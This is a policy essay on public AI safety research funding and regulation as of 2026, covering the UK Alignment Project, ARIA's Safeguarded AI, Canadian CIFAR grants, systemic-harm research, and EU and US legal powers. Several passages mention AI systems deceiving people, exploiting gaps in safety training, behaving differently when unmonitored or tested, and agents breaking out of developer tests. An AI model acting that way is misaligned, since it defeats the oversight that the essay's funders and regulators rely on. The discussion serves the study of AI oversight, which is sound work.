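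Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Successful applicants could also receive computing power, advice from the institute's alignment team and, for work with commercial potential, private investment. Companies, universities and non-profits could all apply.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It judged each on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team capability and whether anyone could act on the results. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The institute funded 60 projects from eight countries, less than 7.5% of the applications.

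The institute wanted people from outside the field, so it wrote its research questions separately for each discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The first projects include work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Besides the Stanford study of training, the institute picked out two of them:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues a hidden agenda. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board.
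- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information. One of their topics is memory. Designers can make an AI system forget, which they can't do with a human employee, and this may offer new ways to shape its behaviour.

Two of the fund's other advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, support the search for alignment methods with provable guarantees. Lincoln argues that a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, so if a safety method has a gap, training may produce a model that exploits it. A method that has passed every test so far could still have such a gap.

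Sources use the £27 million figure for both the size of the fund and the amount awarded. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described it as money to be made available. In March, Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the consortium was distributing "up to £27m". By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reported that over £27 million had gone to over 60 projects in the first round. These accounts agree if the first round used up the whole fund. The average grant would then be about £450,000, well within the range the institute gave.

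This may also explain why the second round was delayed, since a fund that had spent everything could not have run one without new contributions. In February the institute said applications would open in the summer. By August it had closed applications and thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The delay hurts the kind of work the fund was meant to attract, because an economist or mathematician thinking of moving into alignment research needs some assurance that there will be money after the first grant.

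### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, a British public agency for ambitious research, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help people understand and limit the risks from other AI agents. The gatekeeper would let an agent act only where there was a mathematical guarantee of safety.

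The method could be applied to an AI system that controls the pressure in a chemical plant. People, and later AI systems, write a world model, a mathematical description of how the plant behaves and what they are uncertain about. They then write a specification, which might require the chance of the pressure passing a certain limit in any year to stay below one in a million. An AI system designs the controller and produces a proof certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification in the world model. Finally, a simple program checks the certificate.

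Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical, so the engineers do not need to trust the AI system that found it. A proof also covers every situation the world model allows, including those no one thought to test.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the model, though. If the engineers forgot that a valve can stick, the proof doesn't cover a stuck valve. ARIA's researchers try to address this by building models that "soundly over approximate" reality, meaning they allow for everything that could happen and perhaps more. A model that allows for too much may make it impossible to prove anything useful. Engineers can describe a pressure limit exactly, but nobody knows how to write an equally exact specification for an AI assistant that should not manipulate its users.

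The programme's stated aim has since changed. ARIA's *Funded projects* now describes fleets of AI agents that model and verify critical computer systems and the physical equipment they control, to make society more resilient. ARIA is also offering money for a cybersecurity track. AI agents were the source of the danger in the original plan, but now they are mainly tools for protecting other things, such as power grids. The mathematics still applies, and secure infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI system could do. But the new aim is closer to public defence than to alignment, so counting the full £59 million as spending on making AI systems themselves safe would be misleading.

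### Canada's programme

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has its research programme at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which has public and private funders. In February 2026, CIFAR committed C$1 million to the Alignment Project and chose four Canadian projects. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

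Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto uses game theory to look for provable limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together. Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta asks whether further training can reliably correct a model that develops bad behaviour after release, or whether developers need a more fundamental fix. Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, generates data from simulated physics. Because he knows the rules behind the data, he can see whether a model has learned them or only something similar.

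Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, studies failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. The difficulty is easy to see with a standard statistical rule. If a model shows no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about

3 / n

Three thousand tests without a failure show only that a model probably fails less than once in a thousand tries. Showing that it probably fails less than once in a million would take three million tests without a failure. Even at that rate, a model with a hundred million users could fail dozens of times a day. Jiang plans to use the statistics of rare events, which researchers have developed for other fields but seldom apply to language models.

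The four grants brought the Canadian programme to sixteen projects. It is broader than the Alignment Project, with research networks on faked evidence in court and on AI's unequal performance across languages. Its grants are much smaller, since C$165,000 is roughly £90,000, about a fifth of the average grant from the UK fund. A grant of that size might pay for a postdoctoral researcher and some computing, but it would not cover testing a new training method on a large model.

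### Results so far

These programmes have produced more plans than findings. The Alignment Project and the new Canadian grants date from February 2026, and when the UK institute and CIFAR announced them, they could describe only what the researchers intended to do. ARIA's teams have had longer, and ARIA marks several of its theory projects as closed, including one at the University of Edinburgh on the programme's core mathematics. Together, the theorists intend to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for writing world models and proofs. That would be a concrete result, but other teams would have to build systems with it before anyone could say AI had become safer.

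The lack of results after ten months is weak evidence against the funding. But until there are results, the case for alignment research rests on the size of the problem, while supporters of testing can cite weaknesses that testers found and developers fixed.

### How a funder could recognise success

The Alignment Project pays grant holders monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. This protects public money from projects that do nothing. But a team can meet every milestone and publish papers without making AI systems any safer. The arrangement may also discourage bold projects, because their researchers can't say in advance what they will have found by a given month.

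A better test is whether a method still works when people try to break it. A funder could have an independent team plant a fault in a model, such as a tendency to lie about one subject, and ask the grant holders to find or remove it without being told what it is. The funder knows the right answer, so it does not have to rely on the model's good behaviour, which is weak evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise naturally, so passing this test would be necessary but not sufficient to show that a method works.

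The letter of November 2026 expressed doubt that present techniques would work on substantially stronger systems, so a funder should also ask whether a method still works on the next generation of models. The researchers could predict the result before those models appear. If the method's success rate falls from 95% on one generation to 60% on the next, it is only a temporary fix.

A developer that accepts a slower or more expensive model to use a safety method also gives good evidence that it believes in the method. Adoption is weaker evidence when the method also improves performance, because the developer would have wanted it anyway.

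A funder also has to judge its projects together. If each of 60 projects had an independent 2% chance of a major advance, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

Fifty-nine failures and one success could then be a good result. This calculation is too optimistic if many projects depend on the same assumption, because they would fail together. That is a reason to fund several disciplines. Accepting many failures for one success also makes it hard to prove that a fund has failed, because its supporters can say that the big success is still to come. A government can guard against this by stating at the start which results, by which date, would lead it to move the money elsewhere.

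## The case for a wider remit: harms to society and public defences

A model can pass every safety test, do exactly what its user asks and still cause harm. If a bank has treated a group of applicants unfairly, a model trained on its past decisions may repeat that unfairness. Safeguards also fail when a criminal downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals.

Some critics of a narrow remit conclude from such cases that national programmes should study harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination, fraud, emotional dependence on chatbots and disruption to work. Others want the money spent on public defences, which protect hospitals, power grids and people's health whichever model an attacker uses.

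### What the UK dropped in 2025

In 2023 Sunak said the UK institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. When Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit.

In his letter to the science committee, Kyle explained the decision by saying that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that he thought the public expected such an institute to focus on serious risks. He also wrote that his department was already dealing with bias in other ways. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge supported new remedies for discrimination, and its work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems can be trusted) was meant to make adoption safe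 across the economy.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, told The Independent that the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called it a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that if the government lost interest in the data that companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would choose that data without democratic scrutiny. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, argues that the narrower scope also gave affected people fewer ways to challenge decisions.

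The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was concerned instead about weak scrutiny, which a wider remit would not fix. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that the UK institute might examine the use of frontier AI in defence. But she feared that superficial checks would give such systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

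The cut was smaller than some of the replies imply. Of the harms that critics usually list, it explicitly removed only discrimination from the remit. Fraud, manipulation and societal resilience stayed on the research agenda, and the institute has since published large experiments on AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. But because discrimination is explicitly excluded, scientists who notice that a frontier model treats ethnic groups differently now have little reason to follow it up.

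### Harms already under way

Advocates of research on social harm can appeal to the government's definition of AI safety. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government has taken the term to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition covers the harm to a family that loses its benefits because of a faulty AI system.

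One argument for a wider remit is that researchers can study harms to society directly. A team can count the people whom a benefits system wrongly accused, change the system and count again. Nobody can yet do this for an AI system that escapes human control, so research on that danger has to rely on simulations and forecasts.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), from the Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab at Delft University of Technology, goes further and criticises the "dominance of technocentric approaches" and their inability to deal with systemic risks. The lab works in the tradition of system safety, in which engineers look for the causes of an accident across the whole system of machines, people and rules. If a hospital introduces a model that recommends drug doses and is right 98% of the time, nurses may check its advice at first and then stop because it is nearly always right.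 When a wrong dose reaches a patient, the hospital could improve the model, but it could also add a second check or change its staffing rules. A research programme that only tests models would not discover that the nurses had stopped checking.

Birtwistle also warned that neglecting risks such as biased AI could turn people against the technology, citing scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. But the best-known Australian and Dutch cases, over welfare debts and childcare benefits, involved software much simpler than a frontier model. They are good evidence for research on automated decisions in government, and weaker evidence that a frontier AI programme should do it. Advocates of a wider remit can reply that officials who trusted a crude program may trust a fluent AI agent even more.

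Canada's programme already runs research networks on some of these harms alongside its alignment grants, so a national programme can cover both.

### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The UK government also tried wider research. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the government designed the programme partly to broaden the institute's remit, and that funding would start at £4 million and grow to £8.5 million. Applications opened on 15 October 2024, and the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* named deepfakes, misinformation and cyber-attacks among the subjects.

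The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, defines systemic AI safety as the attempt to safeguard societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of using AI. It distinguishes this from model safety, which means making the models themselves less dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* uses cyber-attacks to illustrate the difference. An evaluation measures how much a model could help an attacker, while systemic research examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to the attack and how to reduce that vulnerability.

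The institute asked for projects that would identify weaknesses in society over the next two to five years, produce new data about them, or test ways to fix them. Each project could receive up to £200,000. Its leader had to work in the UK, though up to 30% of the grant could go to partners abroad. Grant holders kept their intellectual property but had to make every reasonable effort to publish what they learned, and to release any software under an open-source licence. Because the organisers expected many applications, they reserved the right to choose the shortlist partly by lottery.

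More than 300 applications arrived, according to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20. It announced the awards after its change of name, so the new remit did not stop it from paying for research on workers and misinformation. The projects included:

- A study by Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham of how organisations could investigate AI incidents and learn from them.
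- Work by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and a partner on AI in high-hazard industries.
- A project by Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London on the skills workplaces need to counter systemic risks from AI.
- Research at Ulster University on the use of AI agents in judicial decisions.

Other projects were closer to ordinary model safety, which suggests that the programme interpreted "systemic" broadly. One Oxford team set out to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer, and another studied how an AI system should choose when neither of two options is better.

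The project with the clearest public result was at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025*, wrote that his team was using a grant to study AI-enabled disinformation during crises and would report in early 2026. His centre published a report on this subject in February 2026, almost certainly from the same project. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, the researchers warned that people were using AI after terror attacks and similar events to spread conspiracy theories and incite violence, and that the government's crisis plans could not cope with the speed and scale. They wanted clear protocols for how officials should respond. They also wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to look into AI's role, according to The Independent's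 *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*.

Turing Institute researchers also examined the false news that spread after the murder of children in Southport in 2024. *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* (Regent, 2026) reports their findings on Channel3Now, the website that first published a false name for the suspect. The evidence suggested that AI had generated the misinformation with little human editing, and that the site existed to earn advertising money. No capability test would have found this, because language models have long been able to write plausible news stories. The harm came from the advertising income and the lack of a prepared official response.

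One good report doesn't show that the whole programme worked. The guide for applicants promised a second phase of larger grants, and listed finding promising directions for it as one of the main measures of success. The institute's grants page describes the 20 projects as under way and doesn't mention a second phase. The subject continued to be covered by the Challenge Fund, whose four priorities include societal resilience, according to Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*. But the £4 million for the first phase is about a seventh of what the Alignment Project raised, so the wider research was always a small part of the institute's grant-making.

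### Defences that work whoever builds the model

Supporters of public defences point first to the spread of open-weight models, which are only months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Narayan said in October 2026 that such models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". The government can ask an American company to improve its safeguards, but it has no such influence over a model anyone can download.

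Suppose criminals make 1,000 AI-assisted attempts to break into hospital computer systems each year, 600 with closed models and 400 with open-weight ones, and one in ten of each kind succeeds. Perfect safeguards on the closed models would prevent at most 60 of the 100 break-ins, and none if all the attackers switched to open-weight models. Better hospital security that halved the success rate would prevent 50, whichever models the attackers used.

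Defences can also be worth having even if the forecasts about AI are wrong. A system that detects a dangerous virus early is useful whether the virus arose naturally, escaped from a laboratory or was released by a terrorist.

The UK government put this approach at the centre of the package it announced on 24 October 2026. Narayan wanted Britain to become "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack" with AI, as he put it in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the defensive programmes:

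| Programme | Purpose | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Use AI to detect and monitor biological threats | £100m |
| Rest of the National AI Biosecurity Initiative | Strengthen surveillance and develop medical countermeasures | £65m |
| National Cyber Shield | Use AI agents to improve cyber defences | £60m |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | Find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | £70m |

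These items total £295 million, more than twice the additional £120 million for the UK institute. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the whole package at about £600 million, including money for British AI companies, chip design and regional projects.

The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says it will begin by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. It will work with the agencies for human health, animal and plant health, and defence science. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for emergencies and for AI-designed medicines.

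The government says the lab has up to £300 million behind it, but only £100 million of that is public money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. The lab can use credits to run the companies' models but not to pay virologists or buy sequencing machines, and the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. The lab may also come to depend on two suppliers whose own models could add to the biological risk. Even so, access to the strongest models could be valuable to a new lab that would otherwise struggle to get it.

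The cyber programmes have produced more results. The Cabinet Office says two government pilots with frontier AI have helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, although this count doesn't measure how serious they were. The Cyber Shield's budget includes a £25 million challenge fund for British companies. Officials will also plan a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where operators of essential services could try out AI security agents.

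Such tools bring risks, because an agent that can repair a power company's network can also break it. The Treasury has not said when it will deploy the tools or how far they will act without human oversight (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). The government is separately working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents and how to identify and report near misses, a subject close to that of Macrae's grant.

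### The case for a specialised body

One argument against a wider remit is that it would spread staff too thinly. The UK institute has just over a hundred technical experts and six risk domains, or about 17 people per domain if divided evenly. Doubling the number of domains would leave about eight for each. Teams that test the same abilities in one model after another build up tools, comparisons and a sense of which results are unusual. A cyber specialist who spends half the year on discrimination in hiring learns both subjects more slowly.

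People who agree that the institute should specialise can still disagree about what it should specialise in. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) describe technical staff as the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They want the institute to concentrate on work where it adds unique value, and not to become a research funder. But they also want it to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, which they admit would need a political decision to widen its mandate.

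Defenders of a narrow remit add that other parts of government already deal with social harms, often through laws that a research institute could not make. Narayan cited the ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Research on AI and jobs also has its own funding. Stan reports £23 million over three years for a separate AI Economics Institute, and HM Treasury promises £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry.

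But an agency can be responsible for a problem without being able to deal with it. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes research, co-written by Ardi Janjeva of the Alan Turing Institute, that found the police poorly prepared. Kyle's assurance about bias also needs checking again, because it depended on the work of a department that the prime minister broke up in July 2026.

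The specialists' argument for a narrow remit applies more strongly to a single institute than to a national programme, because a government can give a new subject to a new body, as the UK did with the AI Biosecurity Lab. This avoids overstretching the institute, though the two bodies may compete for the same scarce experts.

### A test for inclusion

A government could decide which harms belong in a national programme by asking about severity, dependence and competence. The UK institute already chooses its topics in a similar way, but it asks whether a government-backed body is best placed to act, which is less strict than asking whether any other body can.

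- **Severity.** Could the harm kill or ruin many people, or do lesser damage to millions? Counting both prevents the test from favouring rare catastrophes automatically.
- **Dependence.** Would the harm be much smaller if AI had stopped improving two years ago? If not, a programme on frontier models has little special to offer.
- **Competence.** Does another body have the duty, the money, the technical skill and the access to models that the work requires? A body that lacks one of these is not yet competent.

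A harm belongs in the programme if it is severe, depends on frontier models and has no competent body to deal with it. The answers below are judgements that new evidence could change.

| Harm | Severe? | Depends on frontier models? | Another competent body? | Include? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring or benefits | Yes | Mostly no | Partly | Not yet |
| Fraud | Yes | Partly | No, police lack skills | Yes, for new AI methods |
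| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Uncertain | Probably | None obvious | Yes, on a small scale |
| Effects on work | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the AI Economics Institute gets the access it needs | No, but share test results |
| Biological attack | Yes | Increasingly | Partly, health agencies lack AI expertise | Yes, for the AI research |
| Attack on infrastructure | Yes | Increasingly | Yes for routine security, no for AI agents | Yes, for research on agents |

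Discrimination is the hardest case. It does not meet the dependence criterion, because simple software can discriminate too, so the evidence available in early 2025 supports Kyle's decision. That conclusion would change if employers handed whole hiring decisions to frontier agents, because equality regulators would then need technical help that few other bodies could give. Permanently excluding discrimination by name is therefore a mistake, and a yearly review would be better.

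Emotional dependence on AI gets a small programme because nobody knows how severe it is. The first study should measure how many people it affects and how badly. Whether to fund a second should depend on the results.

Only part of the October package passes the test as well. The AI Biosecurity Lab's research does, but most of the £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures would be worth spending even if AI had never existed, so it belongs with public health. Finding ordinary flaws in government websites is the job of the National Cyber Security Centre and the departments that run the sites, but research on whether AI agents can defend a network without damaging it belongs in the programme.

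Agencies could exploit the question about competence by neglecting a subject until the frontier programme had to take it over. If an agency lacks only skill or access, lending it specialists may cost less than moving the work. The UK institute could lend specialists on fraud through its partnership with the Home Office on criminal misuse, provided that the police acquire the skills themselves.

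## Research for a regulator or research by consent: two views of legal power

When the UK institute finds that a new model is dangerous, it tells the developer, which decides what to do. Some critics see this as a basic flaw and want the research to serve an authority that can demand information from companies and act on what it learns. Supporters of the present arrangement reply that companies tell a scientific partner more than they would tell a regulator. The EU has given its AI Office legal powers, while the British and American programmes rely mainly on consent. In autumn 2026, however, politicians in both countries proposed plans that would bring them closer to the EU's approach.

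### Why consent may fail

Consent is enough as long as the developer and the government want the same thing. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a new model will make possible an attack costing the public £1 billion. The expected harm is £300 million. A delay to repair the model would cost the developer £50 million, so the country gains from the delay unless users would lose a great deal by waiting. But the developer would bear only part of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. If its share is s, it has a financial reason to delay only if

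s × 0.3 × £1,000m > £50m

which means a share of more than one sixth. A developer that expects to bear a tenth of the damage would lose £30 million on average by releasing the model and £50 million by waiting, so it releases.

The government could order the delay, or it could make the developer liable for more of the damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework for regulation, treats liability for severe harms as the backstop that would attach consequences to a developer's other duties. But the framework stated this liability only as a principle, and someone would still have to turn it into a workable standard.

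In practice the two sides may also disagree about the 30%. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when public and company assessments differ. The committee concluded that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept.

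Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups made a similar case to the US Senate in September. They wrote that developers' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

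### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

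The Act gives the Commission, acting through the Office, several ways to check and enforce this:

- **Documents.** It can demand a developer's technical documentation, including the results of safety tests, and any further information it needs to judge compliance.
- **Evaluations.** If the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other means, including the source code.
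- **Alerts.** A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert can lead to an evaluation.
- **Corrective measures.** The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines.** A developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

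The developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the powers to enforce them did not take effect until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the Office can therefore use every power on the list against the newest frontier models, though it has had these powers for only four months.

The Office relies on research to use these powers. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance worth about €9 million, in six lots. Five covered kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The sixth was for software to evaluate AI agents. The contractors' work includes modelling how each harm might arise and building tests for it, much as the UK institute does. The sum is less than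 a third of what the Alignment Project raised, and it pays for evidence for enforcement rather than new alignment methods.

Serving a regulator can improve research, since a test that might lead to a billion-euro fine has to withstand challenges from the developer's lawyers. It can also narrow research, because an official who needs to prove a breach of a particular duty has little use for a speculative study of how AI systems might behave in five years, however important the subject.

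The EU has kept an element of consent too. Developers can sign a code of practice that explains how to meet their duties, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have. Meta refused, and has to show compliance in some other way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sees signs that American states and foreign governments are starting to agree on this lighter kind of rule, in which developers write, publish and follow safety frameworks.

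The Act also has no licensing stage for general-purpose models, so a developer may release one without the Office's approval. The Office can restrict the model only after it has found a problem and gone through a procedure.

### Three American bills

The American proposals of late 2026 would give officials more control over the release of AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which is law. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

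| Proposal | Who would test | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft), Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block release |

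The MONITOR Act changes whether a model can be released if officials take no action. A blocking power allows release unless an official intervenes in time, while a licensing system requires an official's approval first. Licensing gives more protection against a danger that testers are slow to find, but an understaffed office could delay safe models for months.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that would also have given the US centre a basis in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a separate FRONTIER bill on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties: model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk management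 plans, independent audits and incident reports. Larger developers would have had to do more than smaller ones.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the July version would also let officials suspend a model's development or deployment, and its federal rules would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. State law has also been an obstacle to agreement in the Senate. Negotiators there were working on a draft that combined a ban on state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

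The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office promises civil penalties for violations, emergency authority for cases of "serious and immediate danger", and due process for companies. Evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally, for example to build the next model, and before it released them. The government could also limit how fast developers increase capabilities and require them to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the US centre ban fully automated AI research.

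Most of the draft bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency orders would be available almost at once. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, they would match the abilities those closed models had when the bill passed, and make them freely available, long before the routine tests begin.

The bills also depend on someone being able to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that, under the framework it examined, a release gate would bind only to the extent that the US centre had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It also thought that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry starting from nothing. That favours the SAFE AI Act's choice of testers over those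 in the other two bills, provided that Congress funds them.

A statute can also weaken a government's legal powers. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Supporters of legal powers therefore have to ask what a particular law would permit.

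### The case for a programme without powers

Supporters of consent can point first to the UK institute's achievements. Its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In a June 2026 House of Lords debate on AI and national security, a government minister said the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

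The argument from candour is that engineers will volunteer more to a research partner than to a regulator. Suppose a developer's safety team notices that a model sometimes behaves oddly when its input gives no sign that it is being monitored. The team doesn't understand the behaviour and isn't sure whether it is dangerous. It can share its logs with a research partner and ask for help, but before it shares them with a regulator, the company's lawyers may want to check them for evidence of a breach. A law can require the company to answer questions, but officials would have to know to ask about the behaviour.

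Aviation offers a precedent for keeping researchers separate from enforcers. American pilots had been reluctant to confess mistakes to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since 1976 they have been able to report safety problems confidentially to the space agency NASA, which studies the reports but cannot punish anyone. The FAA, which can punish pilots, agreed to limit its use of the reports, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The precedent is not a case for doing without enforcers, since pilots also report because the FAA offers some protection from penalties in return.

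Consent is also faster. Testers and engineers can agree on a new experiment in an afternoon, without a legal notice or an appeal. Voluntary standards can follow research more quickly than statutes can. The US centre's mission of June 2025 includes writing guidelines on the security of AI systems and helping industry with voluntary standards. The centre met foreign counterparts and companies in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of agreed practices about two months later. The EU took more than five years to go from proposing the AI Act to being able to fine a model's developer. The comparison overstates the advantage of consent, since a list of practices binds nobody, but a new testing method might be out of date after five years.

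The American case for consent has recently weakened because the government has begun to pressure developers. By September 2026 leading developers had voluntarily agreed to make their frontier work more visible, which even the campaign groups that wrote to the Senate counted as progress. Then the White House's task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

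US government pressure on AI companies has already affected Britain. In the June debate, a member of the Lords said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to people who were not US citizens. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the administration also temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing frontier models. By October, the UK institute had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A company that expects such orders isn't really free to refuse an agreement, and it has no published procedure to rely on if it objects, so a clear statute might suit companies better than "voluntary" rules.

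### The British debate of autumn 2026

British ministers have given different answers about legal powers for the institute. In March 2025, when asked about giving it regulatory powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, said the government intended to legislate on the most powerful AI systems. By July, when asked about statutory powers for the institute, she said only that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar answer in October 2025 when asked about binding regulatory functions.

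Regulation at the point of use works when a hospital or a bank deploys an AI system, because both already have regulators. It is less effective when an agent breaks out of a developer's test, as several did in 2026, because the organisation harmed may never have chosen to use the system.

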